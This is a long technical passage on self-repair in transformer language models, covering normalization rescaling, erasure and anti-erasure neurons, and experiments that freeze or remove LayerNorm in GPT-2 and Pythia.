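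The two columns add up to the same logit change and differ by at most 0.01 in any row, so the choice of scale hardly matters for single heads. It would matter for a large ablation. If D were −5 and the ratio 1.10, normalization would account for 0.7 logits at the old scale and 1.2 at the new one.

A third convention would be to compute each run's direct effects with that run's own divisor. This leaves no separate normalization term, because every component's contribution already includes the rescaling. But if the components that run before the ablated head supply 9 of the 12 logits, a ratio of 1.02 makes their contribution appear to rise by 0.18, even though the ablation can't change their outputs. The old-scale convention avoids this by counting the divisor's effect in a single term.

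What the split can't do is collect all the effects of normalization. Each later head and MLP also normalizes its own input, and those divisors shrink too if the stream is shorter at that point. Imagine an MLP neuron that ignores everything the ablated head wrote. If the stream entering its layer is 2% shorter than before, the neuron's input still rises by 2%, say from 3.00 to 3.06, and so its output changes. The split enters that change under "later MLPs", even though the cause was a normalization step. N covers the final normalization only. (Separating the two requires freezing the inner divisors as well, as Gong and colleagues did in GPT-2 small.)

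A later MLP can also lower N by reacting to the ablation with a long vector unrelated to the correct token. The MLP's direct effect on that token stays the same, but the stream gets longer and N falls, so N isn't just the passive effect of one missing output. Rushing and Nanda also mention a version that holds all later components fixed and lets only the divisor change. This still recovers a significant part of the logit, but they don't give a number.

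Rushing and Nanda computed N in logits on each head's top tokens and found that it contributed substantially in the later layers. Their normalization plots cover six of the seven models, omitting Llama-7B, which is the largest and the only one that uses RMSNorm. The algebra is the same for RMSNorm, but the measured sizes come from LayerNorm models with at most about a billion parameters.

### Where the 30% comes from

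A repair of 0.3 logits restores 75% of the effect of a head that contributed 0.4 logits, but only 10% of the effect of a head that contributed 3. To compare heads, Rushing and Nanda therefore divided N by the head's clean direct effect on the same token. They set negative ratios to 0 and ratios above 100% to 100%, then averaged the results. In most of the six models, the averages for many layers were around 30%.

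They had good reason to cap extreme values, because a small direct effect can make the ratio very large. For example, a direct effect of 0.002 and a normalization effect of 0.2 give a ratio of 10,000%, and one such token among a thousand shifts the average by ten percentage points. When they averaged over all tokens without capping, their plot needed an axis from −15,000% to +15,000%, and they call those values uninterpretable.

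The cap biases the results because it sets every negative ratio to zero, and a negative ratio means that normalization made the loss worse on that token. Here are four invented patterns of ratios.

| Ratios on a head's tokens | Plain average | Average after capping |
|---|---|---|
| Half +300%, half −300% | 0% | 50% |
| Half +60%, half −60% | 0% | 30% |
| All +30% | 30% | 30% |
| Three in ten +400%, the rest −50% | 85% | 30% |

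In the first row, normalization helps and hurts equally, yet the capped average is still half of the direct effect. The second row is more worrying because it gives the published 30% even though normalization restores nothing on average. The last row shows that the cap can also hide a large effect. A capped average of 30% is therefore compatible with many different underlying averages.

For some heads, the real data probably look like the second row, with noise counted as repair. If a head's output is orthogonal to the rest of the stream and about as long as its replacements, the previous section's geometry puts S/S′ at 1 on average. In practice the ratio would fluctuate around 1, and a capped average would make those fluctuations look like repair. But noise can't explain all of the measured repair. For L11H2, the divisor shrank on nine in ten tokens under resampling, while pure noise would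 shrink it on about five in ten. The plot of N in logits is stronger evidence because it involves no division or cap, and it also shows normalization repairing heads in the later layers.

The size of the restoration is also plausible. Removing a direct effect of 1 from a logit of 12 leaves 11, and multiplying 11 by a ratio of about 1.027 adds back 0.3, or 30% of the effect. That ratio is well inside the range measured for L11H2.

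The 2% filter removes most of the tokens with tiny direct effects, which produce the absurd ratios, so the cap may have had much less effect after filtering. The paper's appendix reports the result only with both steps or with neither, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the change. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that both steps have an important influence on the final numbers.

Dividing the total repair by the total direct effect would have made the cap unnecessary. If one token has a direct effect of 2.0 and a normalization repair of 0.4, and another has 0.1 and 0.3, the individual ratios are 20% and 300%. These average 160% without the cap and 60% with it, while the ratio of the totals is 0.7/2.1, or 33%. This ratio keeps the negative values and gives little weight to tokens on which the head had little direct effect. It would still not show the variation between tokens, but its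 meaning would be clear.

### Three readings of one number

The paper describes its 30% figure in three different ways. In the body text, normalization can explain around 30% of a head's *direct effect*. In the list of findings at the start and in the discussion, the 30% refers to the *self-repair* of direct effects. In the appendix, normalization's repair is larger than the head's direct effect in 30% of *cases*.

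The table below shows four invented heads. Every head has a direct effect of 1.0 on each of ten tokens and a capped average of 30%.

| Head | Repair by normalization | Average repair from all sources | Normalization's share of the self-repair | Tokens where normalization restores more than the direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 on every token | 0.6 | 50% | 0% |
| B | 1.5 on three tokens, 0 on seven | 0.9 | 50% | 30% |
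| C | 0.3 on every token | 0.3 | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0.3 on every token | 0.2 | 150% | 0% |

Head C stands for any last-layer head in a parallel-attention model, where normalization's share of the self-repair is 100% however small the repair is. For head D, later components did worse without the head and lowered the token's logit by 0.1, which pushes normalization's share of the net repair above 100%. The published figure estimates a share of the direct effect, subject to the cap, because the calculation divides by the direct effect. Converting it into a share of the self-repair requires knowing how much the other sources restored, which the calculation doesn't use.

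The capped average equals the share of fully repaired tokens only for a head like B, where every token has either full repair or none. For other heads, it is an upper limit on that share. A token on which normalization restores the whole direct effect or more counts as 100%, so if the average is 30%, at most 30% of tokens are fully repaired, and possibly none are, as with head A. This limit does not hold for the appendix's comparison, which uses magnitudes and therefore also counts tokens on which normalization made the loss much worse. If half the tokens have a ratio of +300% and half have −300%, normalization's effect is larger in magnitude than the direct effect on every token, but the capped average is 50%.

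The 30% figure is roughly the average for many layers, not a maximum, although the words "up to" appear before it in several places. Individual heads differ enormously, and on many single tokens normalization restores more than the head had contributed.

Rushing and Nanda caution that the figure isn't precise and recommend treating it as a "directional metric" that points to the existence of the effect. The preprint's abstract says that normalization can repair up to 30% of the direct effect, but the abstract in the ICML proceedings names the mechanism without giving a percentage.

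Later numbers may use a different denominator from the 30%. Ahmad and colleagues report that renormalization explains at most 4.5% of the response they audited in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how much of the change in particular later components was due to rescaling. The final divisor can restore a good part of a head's direct effect even if rescaling explains almost none of that change, so the two results need not conflict.

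## Neurons that stop opposing a removed attention head

Any repair that the final normalization doesn't supply has to come from changes in the output of later heads and MLPs. These could take over the missing head's function, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. Repair can also occur if a later component had been lowering the logit in response to the head's output. Removing the head then removes that opposition too, so part of the lost logit comes back even though nothing has replaced the head.

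### Erasure and anti-erasure

Rushing and Nanda explain this with two components. An early component P adds x to a token's logit. A later component N, which depends on P, adds −0.7x to the same logit, so together they contribute 0.3x. P's direct effect is still x because it excludes N's response. Zero-ablating P removes its x and may also remove N's −0.7x, since N no longer has P's output to respond to. If both are removed, the logit falls by 0.3x instead of the x expected from P's direct effect, so the self-repair is 0.7x. N's opposition to P is called erasure, and the loss of that opposition is called anti-erasure.

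The definition requires N to oppose P because of what P wrote. Suppose instead that a third component, earlier than both, makes P add x and N subtract 0.7x, while P's output has no effect on N. Here are the two cases with x = 1 and the rest of the model adding 10 logits.

| What N responds to | Clean logit | Logit without P | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 + 1 − 0.7 = 10.3 | 10 | 0.7 |
| The third component | 10 + 1 − 0.7 = 10.3 | 10 − 0.7 = 9.3 | 0 |

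The direct effects in the clean run are identical, so a negative direct effect isn't enough to show erasure. We have to intervene on P and see whether N's direct effect changes. N may also depend only partly on P. If N's direct effect goes from −0.7 to −0.5 when P is removed, only 0.2 of its opposition was erasure of P, and the other 0.5 was a response to something else.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, faced the same ambiguity with whole layers. In five of the seven model families they studied, many layers write partly against the layer just before them, even without ablation, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. A shared cause could produce this pattern, so they scaled the earlier layer's output from zero to twice its normal size in the input to the next layer. The opposition weakened and strengthened nearly in proportion,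 which suggests that it depends directly on the earlier layer's output. GPT-2 and Phi don't show the pattern. It also concerns a layer's whole output, so it need not affect the correct token's logit.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate erasure from a true backup. Its output is x + f, where x normally equals some input u. For erasure, f = −x, so the output is zero whether or not x is present. For a backup, f is zero while x is intact and becomes u once x is missing, so the output stays at u. Removing x leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but with erasure x never had any net influence on it.

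### From MLP layers to suppressing heads

The first evidence of erasure came from removing whole layers. When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer that promoted Chinchilla's top prediction, many later MLP layers that had been lowering that token's logit lowered it less. Later attention layers played a considerably larger role in the compensation when the removed layer was early than when it was late. For layer 22 of 32, the MLPs' response predicted the total compensation better than the attention layers' response did, and for layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs that erased less. Compensation was also most regular at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in the changes to later layers' direct effects.

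These totals include every later layer, so they don't depend on selecting the layers that happened to change most. But McGrath and colleagues did not look inside the layers, and they call finer-grained analysis the natural next step.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traced a similar behaviour to single attention heads in GPT-2 small. Given the text "All's fair in love and", early components predict "love" because that word has already appeared. Head L10H7 then attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct "war" more likely. The head's weights are such that, for 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes its logit one of the ten that the head lowers most. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

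Copy suppression produces anti-erasure as a by-product. If we remove the component that was copying "love", L10H7 has less to suppress, so it lowers the logit less.

McDougall and colleagues report that copy suppression explains 39% of self-repair in the task where GPT-2 small picks one of two names. They ablated the three name-copying heads together and measured how much each later head's contribution to the gap between the two names' logits changed. Two suppressing heads, L10H7 and L11H10, supplied 39% of the sum of those changes. The figure is a share of the compensation by later components, not of the logit that the ablation removed. If the ablation removed 3 logits and later heads restored 2 of them, the two suppressing heads would supply 0.78 logits, or 26% of the loss. The calculation leaves out the rescaling by the final normalization, and it comes from one task in one small model.

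Some of the 39% may not be copy suppression in the strict sense, where the head responds to the prediction itself. The name-copying heads clearly drive the two suppressing heads. But when McDougall and colleagues split the copying heads' output into a part that directly raises the name's logit and a part perpendicular to it, the perpendicular part mattered slightly more for where L10H7 attends. They conclude that the prediction in the residual stream explains only some of the suppressing heads' behaviour, and that the backup heads don't seem to depend on it at all.

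(The two suppressing heads also back each other up. Once L10H7 has lowered a token, L11H10 has less left to suppress, so removing L10H7 often makes L11H10 suppress more. That is repair with the sign flipped.)

### Accounting for single neurons

Rushing and Nanda took the analysis down to the neurons of the last MLP layer. If a neuron's fixed vector is v and the number multiplying it, its activation, is a, the neuron's direct effect on the correct token is a × (w · v), where w is the token's direction from before. Its contribution to self-repair is

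(a′ − a) × (w · v),

where a′ is the activation after the ablation. A neuron can raise the correct token's logit in two ways, and lower it in two.

| Neuron's vector | Its activation after the ablation | Effect on the token's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Against the token | Falls | Up: anti-erasure |
| For the token | Rises | Up: the neuron takes over some of the work |
| For the token | Falls | Down: breakage |
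| Against the token | Rises | Down: more opposition |

(The table assumes positive activations, which is approximately right for GPT-2 and Pythia. Their activation function, GELU, never returns anything below about −0.17.)

They looked most closely at L10H11, a head in the second-to-last layer of Pythia-160M. They resample-ablated it on part of The Pile and kept the 2% of tokens on which the last MLP layer repaired the most. For each of these tokens, they picked out the neuron that contributed most to the repair. On most tokens, this neuron had a negative direct effect in the clean run and a less negative one after the ablation (first row of the table).

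In these cases, the last MLP layer as a whole nearly always helped the correct token, often by a lot, so an analysis of whole layers would miss the erasure. Suppose the layer's neurons contribute +2.0 in total, including −0.4 from one neuron, and the ablation changes that neuron's contribution to −0.1. The layer's total rises to +2.3 only because that neuron opposes the token less, but someone looking only at the total might call the layer a backup.

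A neuron that is still negative after the ablation was also opposing something other than this head. In the example, removing the head reduced the neuron's opposition by 0.3, leaving 0.1.

### How few neurons do the work

Rushing and Nanda tested how concentrated the repair is by ablating one head in each of four models: L30H8 in Llama-7B, L9H11 in GPT-2 small, L7H8 in Pythia-160M and L17H4 in Pythia-410M. They chose heads with a large average direct effect and kept the 2% of tokens on which that effect was highest. For each token, they ranked the last layer's neurons by how much each repaired, and divided each neuron's repair by the head's direct effect.

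In Llama-7B, the top neuron repaired 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. That 10% is about 1,100 times the 0.009% each neuron would have supplied if the layer's 11,008 neurons had restored the whole effect equally. But 10% of a direct effect of 2 logits is only 0.2 logits, and in more than half of cases the top neuron may have restored less than 10%.

"The top neuron" means whichever neuron ranked first on a given token, and it usually differed from token to token. For L10H11, Rushing and Nanda took the 2% of tokens with the most self-repair and listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each. No neuron made the list on more than 16% of the tokens. By chance, a neuron would make the top ten out of Pythia-160M's 3,072 on about 0.3% of tokens, so some neurons recur far more often than expected. Some of this repetition may come from neurons whose output simply varies a lot.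 Rushing and Nanda also observed, anecdotally, that the same neurons often repaired across a single prompt.

The direct effects of the other neurons also change. Rushing and Nanda summed the absolute changes in direct effect across the last layer. They suspect that roughly 60% of neurons barely change, while the other 40% change by small amounts that largely cancel but have a large absolute sum. In Llama-7B, the neurons ranked from about 2,000 to 9,000 accounted for less than 15% of the total absolute change, and the roughly 4,000 neurons at the two ends of the ranking accounted for the rest. In Pythia-410M, the top 1,000 of 4,096 neurons accounted for about half of the total.

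Calling these neurons "sparse", as the paper does, can therefore mislead. A few neurons have far larger increases than the rest, and Rushing and Nanda often found that a handful of them added up to most of the layer's net repair. But the ablation affects thousands of neurons, and the net repair is what remains after most of those changes cancel out.

Some of the top neurons also aren't erasing anything. In GPT-2 small and the two Pythia models, the neurons near the top of the ranking typically had negative direct effects in the clean run. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked neuron did. The lower-ranked neurons that repaired L30H8 were mostly not opposing the token beforehand, so we can't call their contribution anti-erasure. Llama-7B is the largest of the four models, but with only one head from each, we can't tell whether the difference comes from size, architecture or the choice of head.

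### Why there is no single percentage

Rushing and Nanda considered giving a summary figure for the neurons, like their 30% for normalization, but decided against it because small changes to the experiment could easily change the result.

Cancellation is a large part of the difficulty. Suppose three neurons in a layer together raise the correct token's logit by 0.35, while many small changes elsewhere in the layer lower it by 0.15. The layer's net repair is 0.20, and the three neurons account for 175% of it. If the small changes lowered the logit by 0.30 instead, the net repair would be 0.05 and the three neurons would account for 700%. If they lowered it by 0.35, the net repair would be zero and the percentage would be undefined.

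Dividing by other quantities avoids this problem but measures different things. Suppose the small increases total 0.25, the small decreases total 0.40, and the head's direct effect was 0.5.

| The three neurons' 0.35 as a share of | Amount | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's net repair | 0.20 | 175% |
| All increases in the layer | 0.60 | 58% |
| All changes, ignoring the sign | 1.00 | 35% |
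| The head's direct effect | 0.50 | 70% |

None of these is wrong, but each also depends on how many neurons we count. Extending the list from three neurons to fifty raises the first figure as long as the extra neurons all have increases, so it is easy to get a large number for anti-erasure by counting more neurons.

The 39% figure for copy suppression also has a net sum as its denominator. It is less prone to this problem because few heads come after the name-copying ones, and because McDougall and colleagues tracked two particular heads rather than a variable number of top-ranked ones. But if some other heads became less helpful after the ablation, their losses would shrink the denominator and raise the percentage.

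### Suppression neurons

Two earlier studies, which did not ablate any attention heads, found neurons that lower the score of a model's own prediction.

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studies Meta's OPT models, which have up to 66 billion parameters. In the first half of each model's layers, many neurons activate only when the current input is one of a few related tokens. One neuron in the largest model, for example, detects variants of "school". It raises the scores of next words such as "district" and lowers the score of "school" itself. More than 80% of these token-detecting neurons lower the score of the token that triggers them.

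This fits the definition of erasure, with the token's embedding as the earlier component, and it shows that MLP neurons can remove information as well as add it. But these neurons erase the word the model has just read, which it usually shouldn't repeat. They are also in the first half of the model, so they run before any late attention head and can't respond to its removal, which means they can't have repaired L10H11 or L30H8.

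The suppression neurons in Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, are much closer. Each lowers the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as years or tokens containing an open bracket, and has little effect on most others. Gurnee and colleagues identified them from the weights by calculating how each neuron's output vector affects the logit of every token in the vocabulary. In five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random starting points, neurons that promote a set of tokens became more common from about halfway through the layers, but suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end of the network. Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

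The last MLP layer, where Rushing and Nanda ran their neuron experiments, is thus among the layers where suppression neurons are most common. These neurons also activate far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a neuron that suppresses years activates when a year is plausible but not certain. They think the model combines many promoting and suppressing neurons, each with its own errors, to get a better-calibrated estimate. Copy suppression may also help with calibration, since removing L10H7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues caution that this effect could be incidental and that the head may have formed for another reason.

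If a head promotes "1970" and a suppression neuron responds to that prediction, removing the head should make the neuron less active. This would also explain why the top repairing neurons differ between texts, since a neuron that suppresses years wouldn't react to the removal of a head that was promoting a bracket. Rushing and Nanda suggest this link but don't test whether the neurons they found are suppression neurons.

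The shared-cause problem from the start of this section also applies here. A phrase like "was born in" could activate both the head that promotes "1970" and the neuron that suppresses years. The neuron would then keep suppressing "1970" after the head was removed, and there would be no repair.

### The trouble with picking the largest increase

Ahmad and colleagues object that earlier studies found anti-erasure neurons by ablating first and then sorting components by how much they changed. They use this objection to argue about whether the opposition exists before the ablation, which a later section covers. The procedure also has a more basic statistical problem, which Rushing and Nanda don't discuss.

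The largest of several thousand changes will be big even if all of them are random. If the changes in 11,008 neurons followed a bell curve centred on zero, the largest would be nearly four standard deviations above zero. So finding one neuron that repairs much more than average is not evidence that it has a special relation to the removed head.

The size of the effect in Llama-7B rules out the simplest version of this objection, in which all 11,008 neurons in the layer are equally noisy. For the largest of 11,008 such changes to reach 10% of the head's direct effect, the standard deviation would have to be about 2.6% of that effect. Independent changes of that size would add up to swings of around 2.7 times the direct effect across the layer, which seems far too much. But real neurons aren't equally noisy. If only 50 are active enough to matter on a given token, the largest change is typically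 about 2.2 standard deviations. Each standard deviation would then be about 4.4% of the direct effect, and the layer as a whole would swing by only 31% of it. That much noise is quite believable, and it would look sparse because few neurons were active to begin with.

The sign pattern is harder to dismiss as chance, but selection can produce that too. Sorting by (ablated − clean) favours neurons with a high ablated value or a low clean value. Although the model is deterministic, so rerunning it would give the same clean values, some neurons will be unusually active on any given text for reasons unconnected with the head. Almost any disturbance to their input will tend to lower their activity towards its usual level. If such a neuron's vector points against the token, its direct effect goes from very negative to less negative, which is the pattern Rushing and Nanda found for L10H11.

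The same disturbance would also reduce the activity of unusually active neurons that support the token, lowering their direct effects. Ranking neurons by the largest increase in direct effect puts these neurons at the bottom, where they are not examined. So we could see opposing neurons become less active on many tokens even if the ablation reduced the activity of both kinds equally.

For L10H11, the choice of tokens makes this worse. Rushing and Nanda kept the tokens on which the last MLP layer repaired most, so large increases were guaranteed before they picked any neurons. The experiment on four heads is better in this respect because they selected tokens by the head's clean direct effect, not by the amount of repair, but they still selected the neurons by their increase.

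Selection doesn't fully explain the results in Llama-7B either. If the top neurons ranked highly mainly because their clean values happened to be low, we would expect negative clean values well beyond first place in the ranking. Rushing and Nanda found them only in first place, so at least some of the repair of L30H8 seems to come from neurons that became more helpful.

Several controls would help to settle this:

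- Rank the largest decreases as well as the largest increases. Erasure of this particular head predicts that opposing neurons lose more of their effect than supporting neurons do. If the two ends of the ranking mirror each other, the ablation is probably just disturbing the layer.
- Run a sham ablation. Add a random vector as long as the change the real ablation makes, or replace a head that has no direct effect on the token, and rank the neurons again. The top neuron's increase should be clearly smaller than when the real head is missing.
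- Use several replacement texts for the same token. A neuron may be reacting to the inserted output instead of to the loss of the original. A neuron picked with one replacement should show a similar increase with the others. This deals with luck in the ablated value, but not in the clean one.
- Pick the neurons on one set of tokens and measure them on another. This removes the bias in the clean value as well. The two sets would have to resemble each other, because the top neurons vary so much between texts.

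The last of these would be easier with a list of candidates made in advance, which Gurnee and colleagues' method provides. We could take all last-layer neurons whose weights suppress years, ablate a head on tokens where it promotes a year, and average the response over the whole list, including the neurons that don't respond. Neurons that suppress brackets would serve as a comparison. If the year neurons suppress less after the ablation and the bracket neurons don't, that would be strong evidence of anti-erasure, and it would not depend on selecting the neurons that responded most.

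Ahmad and colleagues use this kind of procedure in their study of true-or-false judgements. They choose candidate neurons and other directions by the words their weights promote or suppress, and fix the list before running any intervention that varies the signal. The list includes some components that run before the one they intervene on. These can't respond to the intervention, so they serve as a check on the measurement.

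The selection problem affects the single-neuron results much more than the earlier ones. McGrath and colleagues' totals cover all later layers, so the finding that MLPs oppose a prediction less after an ablation doesn't depend on sorting. Wang and colleagues had already identified L10H7 and L11H10 as heads that oppose the correct name in the clean run, and McDougall and colleagues could explain the suppression using L10H7's weights. Some single neurons have large increases, and many of those had been opposing the token, but it is still unclear how much of that opposition was a response to the removed head.

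## Experiments that freeze or remove normalization

The normalization scale is much easier to control than erasure neurons, because each normalization step divides by one number per token, while a layer has thousands of neurons and nobody knows in advance which ones will respond to an ablation. In a frozen-scale control, the experimenter records these numbers in the clean run and reuses them in the ablated run. For a last-layer head in a parallel-attention model, this sets S/S′ to 1 and leaves no self-repair. For earlier heads, any remaining repair must come from later heads and MLPs.

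Rushing and Nanda used this kind of comparison to show that the rescaling occurs. In later experiments, researchers applied the control to a known set of backup heads, trained models to work without normalization, and held the scale constant while computing gradients.

### Replaying an ablation with the clean scales

Gong and colleagues tested an automatic method for finding backup heads on the three name-copying heads of GPT-2 small and their eight known backups. For each of the other 141 heads, they measured how much ablating it changes the output, once with the name-copying heads in place and once with them removed. The head's score is the increase from the first measurement to the second, which should be large for a backup.

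The change in output is measured as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the clean run's probabilities, so a shift that is the same for every token counts as zero. Variance scales with the square of the logit changes, so an effect that is 5% larger has a measured size about 10% larger.

Rescaling could distort such a score. Suppose that removing the name-copying heads reduces the norm of the residual stream, so that normalization amplifies everything else by 5%. A head whose ablation had a squared effect of 0.50 in the intact model would now have a squared effect of about 0.55, a gain of 0.05, without doing anything new. A dormant backup head with a squared effect of 0.01 would gain only 0.001. Rescaling would thus raise the score most for heads that were already important.

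Gong and colleagues recorded the divisor of every LayerNorm in the clean run, including the ones inside the layers, and reran the ablations with those divisors fixed. Replaying the recorded values in an intact run reproduced the original logits to within 0.001, so the procedure itself does not disrupt the model.

| | Ordinary ablation | Scales frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of the eight backups | 0.076 | 0.062 |
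| Average growth of the other heads | −0.001 | −0.030 |
| Detection of the backups (AUC) | 0.941 | 0.983 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen backup scores higher than a randomly chosen other head. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Eight backups and 133 other heads form 1,064 pairs of a backup and another head, so freezing the scales reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs from about 63 to about 18. Freezing the subtracted averages as well as the scales gave nearly the same AUC, 0.978.

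The backups kept 81% of their growth, so most of their response doesn't depend on normalization. Because the score is squared, the 19% loss corresponds to a loss of about 10% in a backup's effect, if that effect was close to zero in the intact model. This loss can't all be attributed to the final normalization, because the control also froze the inner scales.

The average growth of the other heads fell by 0.029, twice as much as the backups', as we would expect if rescaling had been inflating the scores of heads that were already important. The remaining average is negative, probably because many heads acted partly through the name-copying heads and so matter less once those are gone. Large falls in only a few of the 133 heads could also make the average negative.

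Two other results fit this account. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, which should shorten the stream most, but detection was better under the three alternatives they tried: 0.974 with mean ablation, 0.961 with resampling and 0.963 with random values of matching mean and spread. They also searched 5,000 random trios of heads for the 16 that roughly matched the name-copying heads in depth and in how much their removal damaged the task and changed the output. Removing these trios gave an AUC of only about 0.40. If the backups grew merely because the stream got shorter, removing other trios should have exposed them too. This is weaker evidence than the frozen-scale run, though, because the trios weren't matched on the length of the stream.

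### How the backups take over

Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the answer margin, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. The last group in this table is the margin minus the heads' contributions, and comes mainly from the MLPs and the embedding.

| | Clean run | Name-copying heads removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name-copying heads | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
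| Eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Answer margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

(Rounding accounts for differences of 0.01.)

These contributions use each run's own final divisor, so they include any rescaling. But most of the rise in the backups' contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68, must come from changes in the backups' outputs. A ratio S/S′ of 1.05 would lift the contribution only to 0.60, and the residual stream would have to shrink to about a third of its length for rescaling alone to give 1.68.

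The 133 other heads restored about as much as the backups did. Their total contribution also changed sign, which a positive scale factor cannot cause. Some of this is probably anti-erasure by the two heads in this group that suppress the copied name. One of them, L10H7, repeatedly appeared in the top eight when Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their direct contribution to the margin rose.

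To check that the backups' response matters, they removed the name-copying heads again and held the eight backups at their clean-run outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' direct contribution had risen. Other components apparently made up for part of the loss when the backups couldn't respond.

These results don't measure how much of the recovered margin comes from normalization. The frozen-scale figures concern the growth scores, and the table of contributions comes from runs with ordinary normalization. Measuring normalization's share would require comparing the margin of 2.29 with the margin from the same ablation under frozen scales. The evidence also comes from one task in GPT-2 small. It does show that this circuit's backups really change their output, and that rescaling adds a background that makes them harder to spot.

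### Training a model to work without normalization

When experimenters freeze the scale, they impose a fixed value on a model that learned to work with a variable one. Baroni and colleagues instead fine-tuned (briefly trained further) all four sizes of GPT-2 until the models worked without dividing by a variable scale anywhere.

The models without normalization divide by a constant at each former normalization step, using the average of the standard deviation σ over many tokens instead of each token's own σ. This is more disruptive than replaying recorded scales. Replayed scales still vary from token to token and leave the clean run unchanged, whereas a single constant is slightly wrong for almost every token and very wrong for the first token of a text, whose vector in these models can be nearly ten times as long as the others. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim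 (2024) found that switching every normalization step of GPT-2 small to constants at once broke the model beyond recovery.

Baroni and colleagues succeeded in removing layer normalization by taking out one normalization step at a time. They started with the normalization before the first MLP, trained until the loss settled, and moved on to the next layer. They then removed the normalization before the attention heads, treating the part that determines where a head attends separately from the part that determines what it copies. They removed the final normalization last. During training, they added a penalty that discouraged large differences in σ between positions, which the method needed to work on the larger models.

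They also trained a control for each model size, with the same number of steps and learning rates but with normalization left in place. The control lets us separate the effects of removing normalization from the effects of further training. The table gives the average loss on text from The Pile, excluding passages with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, so lower is better.

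| GPT-2 | Original | Fine-tuned control | Without normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing normalization from GPT-2 small raised the loss by 0.086 compared with the original model, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by about 8%. Heimersheim estimates that a loss increase of 0.05 is like shrinking this model from 117 to 93 million parameters. The gap to the control stayed about the same with longer training, so normalization seems to provide a small lasting benefit.

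The one bad failure was on the unfiltered Pile, where the XL model without normalization had an average loss of 130, though its median was an ordinary 1.09. A tiny number of passages raised the average. Presumably they produced unusually long vectors, which led to extreme logits because the model no longer divided vectors by their length.

### An exact measurement of the final rescaling

Baroni and colleagues then measured how much the direct effects of heads in GPT-2 small differ between their definition, which lets the normalization divisor adjust, and the one that holds it fixed.

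This isolates the final normalization, because both versions remove the head's output only after the last layer, where no later head or MLP can respond. The difference between the two results is the zero-ablation repair derived earlier for a last-layer head,

(S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE),

which here holds for a head in any layer, because the model doesn't rerun the layers in between.

They averaged the absolute difference over 1,000 passages of 512 tokens and divided it by the average absolute effect with the divisor free to adjust. The result was 49.07% in the original model, 57.85% in the fine-tuned control and 0% in the model without normalization. The zero had to come out that way, since both calculations are identical if there is no variable divisor. The control matters more here, because it rules out the extra training as the reason for the zero. (The 95% intervals for the two models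 with normalization are wide, about 30% to 66% and 39% to 75%, so we can't conclude that fine-tuning increased the error.)

The 49% figure is calculated from absolute values, so it counts a rescaling that deepens the loss the same way as one that repairs it. The calculation also divides by what is left after the rescaling, not by the head's original contribution. The figure is therefore not the share of a head's effect that normalization repairs. In the following invented cases, a head contributes 1.0 at the fixed scale on each of two tokens.

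| What the rescaling does | Effect with a free divisor | Error | Net share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restores 0.33 on both tokens | 0.67 and 0.67 | 49% | 33% |
| Restores 0.49 on one, removes 0.49 on the other | 0.51 and 1.49 | 49% | 0% |
| Removes a further 0.96 on both | 1.96 and 1.96 | 49% | −96% |

The first case is close to the 30% from ordinary text, but it assumes that rescaling always repairs, which this measurement can't test. The two figures also come from different tokens, because Rushing and Nanda kept only those on which a head had its largest direct effects, while Baroni and colleagues included all of them.

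As written, Baroni and colleagues' formula uses the correct token's raw logit without subtracting the average over the vocabulary. If the raw logits share a large common offset, part of the 49% would be a uniform shift in all the logits, which doesn't change the probabilities.

The measurement shows that the clean divisor can be a poor approximation even for single heads. Ranking heads by their fixed-scale contributions relies on numbers that are off by about half the effect of subtracting the head.

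### The missing self-repair experiment

We could measure self-repair in the models without normalization by ablating a head and letting the later layers run as usual. Any repair would then have to come from heads and MLPs. Comparing the result with the fine-tuned control would show how much self-repair depends on normalization, both inside the layers and at the end of the model.

Baroni and colleagues don't report such a measurement, and nobody else seems to have published one for these models. Making one would require only ordinary ablations on publicly downloadable models.

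Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the models adapted to the loss of normalization in other ways, so a difference in self-repair could come partly from those changes. In GPT-2 medium, for example, the length of the first token's vector stayed between roughly 300 and 500 instead of growing to about 3,600. Baroni and colleagues also found that the share of heads that direct at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. Freezing the scales in the control model would help to separate the effect of rescaling from these other changes, because it removes the rescaling without changing any weights.

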